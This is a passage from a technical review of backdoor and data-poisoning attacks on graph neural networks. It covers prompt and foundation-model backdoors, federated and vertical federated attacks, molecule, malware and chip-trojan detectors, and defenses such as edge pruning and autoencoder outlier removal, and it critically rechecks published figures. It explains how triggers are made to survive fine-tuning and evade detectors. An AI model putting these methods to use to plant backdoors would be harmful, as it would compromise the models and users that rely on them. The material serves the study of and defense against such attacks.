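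The attacker in this case knows the user's task and dataset and supplies both the prompt and the classifier. When Lin and colleagues adapted random subgraphs, GTA and UGBA to poison only the classifier, none of these attacks succeeded more than 32% of the time with GraphPrompt on Cora or PubMed. These classifiers have few or no parameters, so they have little capacity to learn a backdoor in addition to the task.

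TGPA first trains a clean prompt and classifier, then continues training them on a poisoned graph while a generator adapts the triggers. The attacker never shares the poisoned graph, so they can poison any number of its nodes. In the tests below, the user's encoder was a GCN, and the older attacks are the three that Lin and colleagues adapted.

| Attack success rate (%) | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
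|---|---|---|---|
| GraphPrompt, best older attack | 28.9 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| GraphPrompt, TGPA | 91.3 | 94.2 | 88.3 |
| All-in-one, best older attack | 24.0 | 28.0 | 14.0 |
| All-in-one, TGPA | 71.7 | 75.0 | 100 |
| GPPT, best older attack | 47.4 | 63.6 | 50.2 |
| GPPT, TGPA | 81.9 | 73.6 | 70.8 |

TGPA's advantage is smallest with GPPT, another method that uses learned vectors. On CiteSeer with GPPT, all the older attacks and a fixed random trigger reached about 60% success, which suggests that much of that success is ordinary misclassification. Lin and colleagues don't report the figure for a clean prompt, which would settle this. TGPA reduced accuracy by at most 2.9 points across the nine combinations.

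### What fine-tuning removes

A user who fine-tunes on clean data may weaken the backdoor without knowing about it. TGPA's attacker prepares for this by treating fine-tuning as a small unknown change $\delta$ to the prompt $p$:

$$\min_p\ \mathcal{L}_c(p) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_b(p + \delta)$$

$\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss on clean nodes and $\mathcal{L}_b$ is the loss on triggered ones. At each step, the attacker finds the change of size $\epsilon$ or less that harms the backdoor most, and trains the prompt so that the backdoor still works after that change.

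Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifier on clean data with the poisoned prompt fixed. They write that the success rate fell by less than 5%, but their tables show larger drops: from 91.3% to 76.3% on Cora, from 94.2% to 78.1% on CiteSeer and from 88.3% to 74.6% on PubMed. The protection still helped, since the rates after fine-tuning without it were between 38% and 45%. They also report only a slight drop when users train their own classifier from scratch.

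This fine-tuning was odd, however, because it lowered the unattacked model's accuracy too, by 6 points on Cora. A real user would stop or change the settings if accuracy fell.

In GFM-BA, the attacker prepares for changes to the encoder itself. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a GCN and found that most of its parameters barely changed. They estimate which parameters are likely to change, using mixtures of the pretraining graphs as a stand-in for the user's data. They then make several copies of the encoder with random noise added to those parameters, and train the trigger generator to minimize the mean plus the variance of its loss across the copies. A trigger with losses of −0.9, −0.8 and −0.4 on three copies has the same mean loss as one with −0.7 on each, but the second scores better because its loss doesn't vary.

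The table shows attack success rates (%), counting any one class as success, before and after Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder of SAMGPT, a third foundation model.

| | Cora | Photo | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCBA, random cluster | 61.7 → 52.2 | 52.0 → 38.8 | 66.6 → 28.8 |
| CrossBA | 95.2 → 90.5 | 96.8 → 87.4 | 92.0 → 91.4 |
| GFM-BA | 100 → 98.7 | 100 → 96.0 | 100 → 98.6 |

Luo and colleagues list GCBA's drop on Computers as 6.6 points, but this matches GCBA's starting rate on GCOPE instead of SAMGPT, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

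CrossBA takes no special precautions against fine-tuning and still lost less than 10 points. Its results after fine-tuning varied by 10 to 14 points between runs, so the difference in persistence between CrossBA and GFM-BA is small compared with the noise. Both attacks had an easy test because fine-tuning used only five labeled nodes per class, which is 35 nodes on Cora. More labels and longer training could change the encoder much more.

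*Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a backdoor attack on DiGress, a model that creates new graphs by gradually removing noise. Extra training on clean graphs left the attack's success rate close to its original level.

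## What changes when many clients train the model together?

The supplier of a pretrained encoder controls all of its training. An attacker in federated learning usually controls only a few clients, and the honest clients keep changing the model too. In each round, the clients train copies of the current model on their own graphs, and the server averages the copies:

$$w_{t+1} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_t^i$$

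Here $w_t^i$ denotes the parameters of client $i$'s copy in round $t$, and $n$ is the number of clients. If one of five clients moves a parameter by 1 and the others leave it unchanged, the average moves by 0.2. If there are 100 clients, it moves by 0.01.

An attacker could multiply their changes by a large factor to make up for the averaging, but the server might notice them. In *More is Better (Mostly)*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) therefore left the changes at their normal size and used poisoned training data in every round, so that small effects would add up.

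In horizontal federated training, the clients hold different examples. Each might have its own set of molecules or one part of a social network. In vertical training, the clients have the same nodes but hold different features and links for them. For example, a bank, a social network and a shop might hold different data about the same people, with only the bank knowing who repaid their loans.

### One trigger or several parts

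In a centralized attack, one malicious client inserts the whole trigger into its training graphs. In a distributed attack, several malicious clients each insert a different part, and the attacker can combine the parts at test time. The idea of splitting the trigger comes from attacks on image classifiers, where attackers cut a small square of pixels into four pieces.

Dividing a graph into subgraphs is computationally hard, so Xu and colleagues first drew a random subgraph for each malicious client, then combined these to form the trigger for the centralized attack. Each subgraph had 20% as many nodes as the average graph and a density of 0.8. Malicious clients poisoned 20% of their graphs.

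Most tests had five clients, two or three of them malicious. The distributed attack usually succeeded at least as often as the centralized one. For a GAT on the NCI1 molecules, the distributed attack's success rate was 17.5 points higher with two malicious clients and 20.7 points higher with three.

This comparison favors the distributed attack, because three malicious clients poison three times as much data as one. Xu and colleagues also tried giving every malicious client the same part and found that the attack was no stronger than with different parts, but they give no figures.

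The next table shows success rates (%) with 100 clients on TRIANGLES, a synthetic dataset with ten classes. The distributed attack has one malicious client for each part, while the centralized attack always has just one malicious client.

| Model and attack | 5 parts | 10 parts | 15 parts | 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, centralized | 6.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| GCN, distributed | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
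| GAT, centralized | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| GAT, distributed | 3.9 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| GraphSAGE, centralized | 7.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| GraphSAGE, distributed | 6.9 | 8.8 | 10.9 | 20.5 |

When 20% of clients were malicious, the distributed attack's success rate exceeded 10% only for GraphSAGE with at least 15 malicious clients. A classifier guessing at random among ten classes would choose the target class 10% of the time, yet Xu and colleagues describe the attack as still effective. The combined trigger is also unrealistically large. Twenty parts, each a fifth the size of the average graph, have four times as many nodes as that graph, so the parts must overlap in most graphs.

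In most tests, one part of the trigger activated the backdoor about as well as the combined trigger, even when the attacker had trained only with the combined one. Xu and colleagues think this is because the parts are scattered across the graph, so the model learns each one separately. The parts are also dense random subgraphs that resemble one another, and Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that using a new random trigger for every graph worked almost as well as using a fixed one.

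### Learning a trigger for each graph

*Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced random triggers with generated ones. Its attack, Opt-GDBA, first chooses where to put the trigger. One small network scores each node from 0 to 1 on its links, another scores it on its features, and the attacker multiplies the two scores. A node with scores of 0.7 and 0.8 (product 0.56) ranks above one with 0.9 and 0.5 (product 0.45).

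The attacker places the trigger on the highest-ranked nodes. Two more networks then determine the trigger's links and features. They take the client's ID number as an input so that the clients' triggers differ. Each malicious client alternates between training its copy of the model and training its generator.

The tests used 40 clients, or 20 for the small MUTAG dataset, and the server chose half of them at random in each round. By default, 20% of the clients were malicious and poisoned half of their graphs. The table gives success rates for a GIN with four-node triggers. The last column gives the rates when only one client is malicious and poisons 10% of its graphs.

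| Dataset | Same random trigger | Different random triggers | Opt-GDBA | Opt-GDBA, one malicious client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MUTAG | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| PROTEINS | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| DD (proteins) | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| COLLAB | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| RDT-M5K (online discussions) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The trigger's position and shape both contributed. On Bitcoin, the rate fell from 0.99 to 0.81 with random positions, to 0.77 with random shapes and to 0.63 with both.

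Yang and colleagues found that attacks worked better when malicious clients used different random triggers than when they shared one, but the comparison may not be fair. They matched the total number of trigger links across the malicious clients, and the shared trigger had six links while each of the others had four. This implies that a third fewer clients attacked with the shared trigger.

All these rates include test graphs that already belong to the target class, which make up half of the Bitcoin test set. If the model assigns all of those to the target class, the rate of 0.63 for different random triggers means the attack succeeded on only 26% of the other graphs, while Opt-GDBA's 0.99 means it succeeded on 98%. Counting the target-class graphs therefore inflates the weaker results much more than the strongest ones.

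It matters most for the last column. The 438 Bitcoin training graphs are split among 40 clients, about 11 each, so a single malicious client that poisons 10% of its graphs poisons one. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 tests, a clean Bitcoin model assigned 51% of non-target graphs to the target class once they carried a trigger. If a clean model did the same here and also recognized 90% of target-class graphs, its rate would be about 0.70, the same as Opt-GDBA's with one malicious client. The result is therefore weak evidence that one client can plant a backdoor.

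Yang and colleagues tested every attack with a complete four-node subgraph. When they instead combined the clients' random triggers, as Xu and colleagues had, the success rate of different random triggers rose from 0.63 to 0.85 on Bitcoin and from 0.51 to 0.69 on PROTEINS. The combined triggers changed the test graphs much more, and their success rates were still lower than Opt-GDBA's.

### Which factors matter?

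*Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023; published at the ECML PKDD conference in 2025) is a benchmark that varied the conditions of an attack in more than 8,000 runs on 13 datasets. By default, one of the five clients was malicious.

Each client uses its own copy of the model, so an attack's success rate on malicious clients partly reflects their own training on poisoned data. In node classification, most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on malicious clients, but Liu and colleagues cite a rate of only 24.5% on honest ones. In graph classification, the highest rate on malicious clients was 82.2%, and they cite 61.9% on honest ones. An attacker who wants to fool other participants needs the backdoor to work on honest clients, so the rates for those clients are more useful.

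The table summarizes the effect of each factor on the success rate for malicious clients.

| Factor | Range | Node classification | Graph classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger size | 3–10 nodes, or 10–50% of the average graph | Little effect | Larger is better |
| Trigger position | Random, high-degree or clustered nodes | High-degree or clustered nodes usually better | Depends on the GNN |
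| Trigger type | Random or generated | Generated usually better | Random usually better |
| Overlap between clients' data | 10–50% | Inconsistent | Not applicable |
| Malicious clients | 1–5 of 5 | Inconsistent | More is usually better |
| Start of the attack | First round to halfway through training | Earlier is better | Earlier is better |

Trigger size has little effect in node classification because three trigger nodes already work well. In graph classification, the choice of trigger and position matters much more. Small-world triggers on clustered nodes succeeded 82.2% of the time, while GTA's generated triggers in random positions succeeded only 13.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues also found that trigger size has a strong effect in graph classification. On TRIANGLES, raising the size of each part of the trigger from 15% to 30% of the average graph raised the distributed attack's success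 rate from 9% to 80%, while poisoning more graphs helped less.

In the main text of their benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues say that the attack's success rate rises with overlap, possibly because shared nodes carry the backdoor to honest clients. But in the appendix they report no consistent pattern. On Computers, a network of products, the success rate dipped at an overlap of 20%, and on CS, a network of researchers, it hardly changed.

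The benchmark's main text and appendix also conflict on the effect of adding attackers. For node classification, the main text says that more attackers helped the attack against a GCN and a GAT but hurt it against GraphSAGE, while the appendix says that more attackers generally lowered the success rate. The benchmark's attackers work independently, each with their own trigger, so their poisoned data may interfere. In the distributed attack of Xu and colleagues, the attackers combine their triggers at test time, and having more attackers clearly helped.

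### What can the server detect?

The server never sees the clients' graphs, so a defense on the server can use only the parameters that clients send. FoolsGold compares the clients' updates and gives less weight to those that are very similar. It assumes that attackers with the same goal will send similar updates, while honest clients with different data will not.

Xu and colleagues found that FoolsGold failed against both their centralized and distributed attacks. On NCI1 and PROTEINS, it hardly changed the success rates. On TRIANGLES with GraphSAGE, it raised the centralized attack's success rate by about 20 points and lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are similar, so it probably gave the single malicious client in the centralized attack more weight than the honest ones. In the distributed attack, the random triggers change different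 parts of each graph, so the malicious updates may differ from one another as much as honest updates do.

The conference version of *More is Better (Mostly)* reported that another defense, FLAME, also failed, but Xu and colleagues later withdrew this claim because of a mistake in their implementation. The corrected version gives no new results for FLAME, so it doesn't show how well that defense works.

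Xu and colleagues also mention FLTrust but did not test it. In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small, clean dataset and rejects client updates that point in a very different direction from its own update. This method can tolerate a majority of malicious clients, but the server needs trustworthy data.

Yang and colleagues tried to remove Opt-GDBA's backdoor by continuing training for another 200 rounds with only clean graphs, which assumes that the malicious clients have stopped poisoning or left. With four-node triggers and 20% malicious clients, the attack's success rate fell by at most 0.04 on any dataset. With five-node triggers and 30% malicious clients, it fell by 0.14 to 0.32. The paper does not explain why the backdoors with larger triggers and more attackers were easier to weaken.

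Pruning, which removes part of the trained network, also damaged the model. On Bitcoin, pruning 20% lowered the attack's success rate from 0.90 to 0.73 and the model's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.57. Distillation, which retrains the model with guidance from a second one, lowered the success rate by at most 0.06. These results led Yang and colleagues to develop a provable defense that divides each test graph into parts and takes a vote.

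### An attacker without labels

In vertical training, each party runs a GNN on its own features and links and sends the node vectors to the party that holds the labels. That party combines the vectors in a final classifier, computes the loss and sends back gradients, which tell each party how the loss would change with its vectors. A malicious party that doesn't hold the labels cannot relabel nodes.

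BVG, the attack in Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning*, gets around this with up to four nodes that the attacker knows belong to the target class. The attacker might buy this information. Because the labels of these nodes are the target class, the gradients that come back for them already show which changes would make the model favor that class. The attacker uses them to update a trigger $\delta$, a set of small changes to features:

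$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(\delta_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta \ell\right)\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss for the target class, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the changes within a limit $\epsilon$. Suppose the limit is 0.05 for each feature and the current change to one feature is 0.04. If the gradient is negative and the step size is 0.02, the new change would be 0.06, so $\Pi_\epsilon$ reduces it to 0.05.

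BVG is a multi-hop attack. It makes one change to the target's features, another to its neighbors' features, and others to the features of nodes farther away in the graph. This prevents ordinary neighbors from diluting the trigger. In a GNN that averages a node's features with those of its four neighbors, adding 0.05 to the target alone shifts the average by 0.01, while adding it to all five nodes shifts the average by 0.05.

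In vertical training, each party supplies its own features for every node, so a malicious party can easily change the neighbors' features. This would be difficult for most attackers, who don't control those accounts. For example, a social network could alter its data about a loan applicant and the applicant's friends without adding any accounts or links.

With only four known nodes, the backdoor may work after one pass through the training data and fail after the next. The attacker cannot see the final predictions, so Yang and colleagues estimate the backdoor's strength from the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the triggered nodes:

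$$E = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \cos(H_i, H_j)$$

$H_i$ is the vector that the attacker's own GNN gives triggered node $i$, and $n$ is now the number of triggered nodes. If $E$ exceeds a threshold, the attacker accepts the latest changes to their GNN and trigger. Otherwise, they keep the previous versions.

This test is rough because nodes of the same class often have similar vectors without any trigger, and each node's similarity to itself counts toward the average. With four nodes whose vectors have no similarity to one another, $E$ is still 0.25. With one node, $E$ is always 1, so the test cannot reject anything.

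Yang and colleagues divided the features equally among the parties. They report attack success rates of nearly 100% on Cora, Cora_ML and PubMed with three types of GNN, with little loss of clean accuracy. Optimized triggers can also work on unmodified models, so some of this success may not depend on a planted rule.

They also report that BVG remained effective under the defenses they tried. The party with the labels can't easily find the trigger because it receives only vectors from the attacker, not the raw features. In Cora, for example, every feature is 0 or 1, so small fractional changes would be obvious in the raw data.

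## Do the attacks work on molecules, malware and chip designs?

Most of the attacks described so far edit a graph directly. In many applications, however, software computes the graph from another object, such as an app's code or a chip's design file. The attacker then needs a valid object whose graph contains the trigger. For example, a carbon atom normally has at most four bonds, an app has to run, and a circuit has to compute the same outputs as before.

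Xi and colleagues discuss how an attacker could adapt GTA to such rules. If a formula or model can measure how well a graph obeys them, the attacker can add a penalty for violations to the trigger generator's loss. Otherwise, the attacker can allow only edits that cannot break the object, or search by trial and error. Of these methods, Xi and colleagues tested only the safe edits. All three methods are hard to use on some objects. For example, a person can't easily change a fingerprint to match an edited graph.

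| Target of the attack | Where the attacker made the trigger | What the trigger had to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule classifiers, most attacks | Graph only | Nothing |
| Molecule classifiers, one 2026 attack | Chemical record | Valid chemistry |
| Molecule generators | Graph only | Nothing, by default |
| Android malware detector | The app itself | The app's behavior |
| Windows malware and Bitcoin fraud detectors | Graph only | Nothing |
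| Detectors of tampered or pirated chips | Design files | The circuit's function |

All of these attacks are laboratory experiments. In March 2025, Yang, Li and colleagues wrote in *Exploring Graph Neural Backdoors in Vehicular Networks* that only academic research had revealed backdoor threats so far. Their example, a traffic system that misjudges the flow whenever red cars appear, is hypothetical.

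### A public molecular model

Xi and colleagues attacked a publicly available GCN that its developers had pretrained on 456,000 molecules, then reused it to classify compounds in the AIDS and Toxicant datasets. The table compares GTA's success on this model with its success on models that Xi and colleagues pretrained themselves.

| Share of the task's data the attacker has | AIDS, own model (%) | AIDS, public model (%) | Toxicant, own model (%) | Toxicant, public model (%) |
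|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 91.4 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 92.5 |
| 1% | 98.0 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 96.4 |
| 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 |

Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points on the public model. Xi and colleagues conclude that GTA works slightly better on this model, perhaps because the model's broad pretraining transfers well to new tasks, but GTA improved only on the AIDS task. The two simpler attacks, which use one trigger for every molecule, worked better on the public model for both tasks when the attacker had 1% or 5% of the data.

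The user's choice of classifier made some difference. On Toxicant, with the public model, GTA succeeded 99.5% of the time against a naive Bayes classifier, 94.0% against gradient boosting and 90.1% against a random forest.

In these tests, GTA could give the trigger any links and features, so the resulting graph might not correspond to any molecule. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether a compound exists for a given molecular graph.

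### Molecules that pass a chemistry check

Laboratories usually store molecules as text strings, and their software checks each string before building a graph from it. In *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how many attacks pass this check. Their procedure, ChemGuard, admits a molecule only if its string describes valid chemistry and the graph built from that string matches the submitted graph.

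Nguyen and colleagues tested GTA, motif triggers, UGBA and DPGBA on four sets of drug-like molecules, with 10% of the training molecules poisoned. They added a step to each attack to try to turn its graph edits into valid chemical changes. Even so, on average only 5 to 26% of the poisoned molecules passed the checks. The table shows the success rates in percent for two of these attacks and for ChemBack, which they designed to pass the checks.

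| Dataset | GTA, no checks | GTA, checks | UGBA, no checks | UGBA, checks | ChemBack, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP (entry into the brain) | 73.2 | 54.5 | 60.7 | 47.8 | 69.4 |
| BACE (enzyme inhibition) | 48.0 | 27.5 | 67.2 | 15.4 | 98.9 |
| SIDER (side effects) | 66.5 | 50.0 | 86.2 | 53.1 | 99.2 |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 42.8 | 16.7 | 97.1 | 22.8 | 81.8 |

The checks clearly weaken the older attacks, but by how much is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues count a triggered test molecule as a failure if ChemGuard rejects it, so the success rate cannot exceed the share of triggered test molecules that pass. On SIDER, only 11% of GTA's poisoned training molecules passed, yet its success rate was 50%. The researchers split SIDER at random, so training and test molecules should pass at similar rates. One of the figures may be wrong, or GTA may have inserted its triggers differently at test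 time.

There is also no baseline for ordinary errors, which matters most on SIDER, where the unattacked model was only 63% accurate.

ChemBack attaches a small group of atoms to a molecule with a single new bond. It considers only atoms that have room for another bond and discards any result that fails ChemGuard, so all of its poisoned molecules pass. Among the valid candidates, it prefers those that resemble molecules of the target class. It measures resemblance with fingerprints, lists of 2,048 zeros and ones that record which small substructures a molecule contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two fingerprints $u$ and $v$ is the number of entries that are 1 in both, divided by the number that are 1 in at least one:

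$$\text{Tan}(u, v) = \frac{|u \wedge v|}{|u \vee v|}$$

If one molecule has 40 substructures, another has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. The attacker can calculate this without a surrogate model.

Choosing triggers by similarity hardly changed ChemBack's success rate when no defense was used. The similarity rule mainly protected the attack against Spectral Signatures, a defense that looks for training examples with unusual internal vectors. On BBBP, ChemBack succeeded against this defense 68.7% of the time with the rule and 31.5% without it. The attack lowered clean accuracy on BBBP from 86.3% to 81.1%, which a careful user might notice.

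Adding a group of atoms to a molecule creates a different compound, which may have different properties. If the attacker's added group makes a toxic compound harmless, a model that labels the new compound harmless is correct, but the test counts this as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not guarantee biological equivalence and that ChemGuard doesn't test whether a chemist could make the compound.

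### Molecule generators

An attacker can also backdoor a model that designs new molecules. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* attacks DiGress, which trains on molecules whose atoms and bonds are randomly changed, step by step, to bring them closer to noise with a fixed mix of atom and bond types. DiGress learns to reverse these steps, so it can turn random noise with that mix into a new molecule.

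The attacker puts a trigger into some training molecules, keeps it intact while scrambling the rest, and scrambles these molecules toward a different mix:

$$m_B = (1 - r)\, m + r\, m_p$$

Here $m$ is the mix of types in clean molecules, $m_p$ is the mix in poisoned ones, and $r$ sets how far the attacker's mix is from the ordinary one. If carbon makes up 70% of the atoms in clean molecules and 60% in poisoned ones, an $r$ of 0.5 makes the attacker's mix 65% carbon. To activate the backdoor, the attacker starts generation from noise with the attacker's mix, so they must control the sampling as well as the training.

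The default trigger is a chain of three oxygen atoms joined by triple bonds, which is chemically impossible. The attack counts as successful when the generated molecule is invalid. The table gives the percentage of invalid molecules when the attacker poisoned 5% of the training data.

| Model and starting noise | QM9 | MOSES | GuacaMol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, ordinary noise | 1 | 17 | 15 |
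| Backdoored model, ordinary noise | 3 | 17 | 14 |
| Backdoored model, attacker's noise | 100 | 87 | 85 |

The same approach succeeded at least 99% of the time on DisCo, a similar generator.

When the attacker inserted the trigger only once and let the scrambling alter it, the success rate fell to 5% or less. That is below the 17% of invalid molecules that a clean model produces on MOSES, so the researchers probably counted success differently in the two tests.

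In the published formulas, each generation step also puts the trigger back into the molecule. If the attacker's sampling code does this, it inserts the trigger regardless of what the model has learned, which could explain why further training on clean molecules barely weakened the attack.

An invalid molecule is also of little use to an attacker, because ordinary chemistry software would reject it. The paper tests chemically valid triggers only in an appendix.

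### Android apps and payment records

Xi and colleagues made triggers in real objects for one task, detecting malicious Android apps. They converted each app into a graph of its methods and the calls between them, inserted the trigger, and converted the graph back into an app. They limited the edits in two ways:

- The attacker could add calls but not remove any. The new calls had to do nothing, start from a method the attacker controls, and lead to another such method or to one that only reads data.
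- The attacker could change only 15 of the 40 features that describe each method. These count how often certain instructions occur, and the attacker could only increase them.

The table compares this attack with a version free of these limits. In the top row, the attacker could change only the calls.

| What the attacker could edit | Success rate, real apps (%) | Success rate, graph only (%) | Accuracy lost, real apps (points) | Accuracy lost, graph only (points) |
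|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 94.3 | 97.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Calls and features | 96.2 | 100 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The limits lower the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. The dataset has only 211 apps, and every published rate matches a whole number of apps out of 106, so the gaps are probably three or four apps. A test set of 106 apps would also include some that already belonged to the target class, which would inflate every success rate.

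Xi and colleagues installed the edited apps on a device and confirmed that they still worked and still contained the added calls. They acknowledge that a defender could decompile an app and remove calls that do nothing. They chose the smaller class in each dataset as the target, so the experiment does not necessarily represent a malware author who wants an app to pass as harmless.

GTA's 100% success rate on Windows programs and its results on Bitcoin came from edits to the graph alone. On Bitcoin, letting the attacker change 50% of the features instead of 1% raised the success rate by 15 points. A fraudster cannot freely rewrite payment records, so the lower success rate is probably more realistic.

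### Circuits that keep their function

Chip companies often buy parts of a design from other firms. A seller could hide a hardware trojan, a malicious change that leaks secrets or disrupts the chip, in one of these parts. GNN4TJ is a GNN for detecting trojans in a graph of how data flows through the design. GNN4IP checks for pirated designs by computing a vector for each of two circuits and reporting piracy if the vectors are similar enough.

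Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2023) attacked both detectors in *PoisonedGNN*. They assume that a company outsources training to a malicious provider, who poisons the training circuits and returns a backdoored model. Random subgraphs, the usual trigger in attacks on graph classification, don't work here because they can connect two outputs to the same wire, which breaks the circuit.

Their trigger instead inverts a signal an even number of times, using an operation called XOR. For example, XOR with 11111111 flips every bit of 01101001 to give 10010110, and repeating the operation restores the original value. The attacker inserts a chain of these inversions just before one of the circuit's outputs. The circuit still computes the same results, but its graph now contains a distinctive chain of nodes, which the attacker can lengthen to make the trigger larger.

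Adding a constant and then subtracting it would also preserve the function. But in the example from Alrahis and colleagues, only one of eight bits in those steps ever changed, whereas every bit changes with XOR. A routine test for inactive parts of a circuit could therefore reveal the addition and subtraction.

The piracy test used 74 versions of three circuits, which form 2,701 pairs. When the trigger was 2% of the circuit's size, the attack's success rate rose from 67% to 100% as the share of poisoned data rose from 10% to 60%. When the trigger was 20% of the circuit's size and 20% of the data was poisoned, the success rate was 100% and clean accuracy stayed at 100%. Most of the circuits in the test pairs had probably also appeared in training pairs, so the results are weak evidence about new designs.

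The trojan tests were much smaller. Alrahis and colleagues trained GNN4TJ on all but one type of circuit, then tested it on versions of the type left out: five each of an encryption circuit (AES) and a microcontroller (PIC), and eight of a serial port circuit (RS232). Their clean models were 82.5% accurate on average across the three types. With triggers of 20% of the circuit's size, the attack succeeded 83% of the time on average, but clean accuracy fell to 57%. With 50% triggers, clean accuracy was 78%. The paper assumes that a company checks accuracy before accepting the model, and such a company would probably reject the models with 20% triggers.

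To reduce this loss, Alrahis and Sinanoglu (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*, trained a second GNN to recognize the XOR trigger and left the trojan detector unpoisoned. The combined system reports a trojan only if the detector finds one and the second GNN finds no trigger. The table shows their results in percent.

| Circuit type | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, 20% trigger | Success rate, 20% trigger | Accuracy, 50% trigger | Success rate, 50% trigger |
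|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 80 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| PIC | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| RS232 | 87.5 | 75 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 100 |

In a test set of five circuits, each circuit accounts for 20 percentage points. In another test by Alrahis and colleagues, a model that called every circuit trojan-free was right on one of five AES circuits, one of five PIC circuits and one of eight RS232 circuits, so each test set had only one trojan-free circuit. The success rates of 80% and 87.5% match four out of five and seven out of eight, so they apparently include that circuit, which already belonged to the target class.

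The combined system also contains twice as many GNNs as the company ordered. The company could notice this if it received the model's files, but not if it only sent designs to an online service.

The largest triggers are easy to notice in the design. The AES circuit's graph has about 14,000 nodes, so a 50% trigger adds about 7,000. But Alrahis and colleagues argue that a buyer without an original copy has nothing to compare the design's size with.

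A synthesis tool removes the XOR chain when it turns the design code into logic gates, because the chain's operations cancel out. Alrahis and colleagues obtained identical gate-level circuits with and without the trigger. The finished chip therefore contains the trojan but no trace of the trigger that helped to hide it. But a buyer could also remove the trigger by running the tool first and giving the GNN the simplified circuit. Alrahis and colleagues suggest that conditional statements might make a trigger survive this step, but they did not test any.

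## Does removing suspicious edges and nodes stop a backdoor?

A chip buyer can remove the XOR trigger by simplifying the circuit before giving it to a GNN. The owner of a citation network or a payment graph has no such tool and must guess which links and nodes an attacker added. Every method for guessing relies on an assumption about what triggers look like or how they work, and attackers have learned to build triggers that violate several of these assumptions.

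### Cutting links between unlike nodes

Similarity pruning assumes that ordinary neighbors have similar features and that trigger nodes don't resemble the nodes they attach to. Dai and colleagues proposed it in 2023 to show how easily a defender could break existing triggers. The defender computes the cosine similarity between the two nodes on every link, deletes the 10% of links with the lowest similarity, and trains the GNN on what remains.

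Take a target with features $(3, 4, 0)$, a vector of length 5. An early, unconstrained trigger node might have features $(4, -1, 8)$, with length 9. The similarity is

$$\frac{3 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot (-1) + 0 \cdot 8}{5 \cdot 9} = \frac{8}{45} = 0.18$$

A matched trigger node with features $(2, 2, 1)$, of length 3, scores $14/15 \approx 0.93$. If the lowest-scoring 10% of links in the graph are those scoring below 0.4, the defender cuts the link to the first trigger node and keeps the link to the second.

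A poisoned node keeps its false label even after it loses its trigger, so in a stricter version the defender also discards the labels of the nodes at both ends of each deleted link. The table shows success rates (%) for a GraphSAGE model on OGB-arxiv with 2,400 poisoned nodes.

| Trigger | No defense | Pruning | Pruning, labels discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph, features copied from real nodes | 61.0 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
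| Random subgraph, features drawn from a normal distribution | 70.8 | 31.2 | 15.3 |
| GTA | 94.8 | 1.4 | 0.04 |

Elsewhere, Dai and colleagues report higher attack success rates for the two random triggers without a defense, 75.5% and 85.9%, using the same number of poisoned nodes. The exact size of the drop is therefore uncertain.

The defender deletes a tenth of the links whether or not anyone has attacked the graph. Cora's training graph has about 3,500 links, and ten three-node triggers add at most 40, so at least 300 of the deleted links are genuine. On unattacked graphs, pruning lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 3.4 points on Cora, Flickr and OGB-arxiv and left it almost unchanged on PubMed. Dai and colleagues call the loss negligible, but they were describing their attacked OGB-arxiv models, which lost only about 1 point.

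UGBA defeats the rule by penalizing unlike neighbors when it trains its trigger generator.

### Removing nodes that an autoencoder rebuilds badly

Outlier detection compares each node with the graph as a whole instead of with its neighbors. The assumption is that trigger nodes are unusual. Zhang and Dai used an autoencoder called DOMINANT, which rebuilds both the features and the links of each node:

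1. The defender trains the autoencoder on the poisoned graph and measures how badly it rebuilds each node.
2. They set a cutoff that 3% of the nodes exceed, remove those nodes and train the GNN.
3. At test time, they keep the autoencoder and cutoff fixed and remove any new node above the cutoff.

Multiplying the matched trigger node's features by 30 gives $(60, 60, 30)$. Its similarity to the target is still 0.93, so pruning keeps it. If ordinary features run from 0 to 5, the autoencoder might rebuild $(2, 2, 1)$ as $(1.8, 2.1, 1.0)$, an error of 0.2, but it has never learned to produce values near 60. If it rebuilds the large vector as $(5, 5, 3)$, the error is 82.

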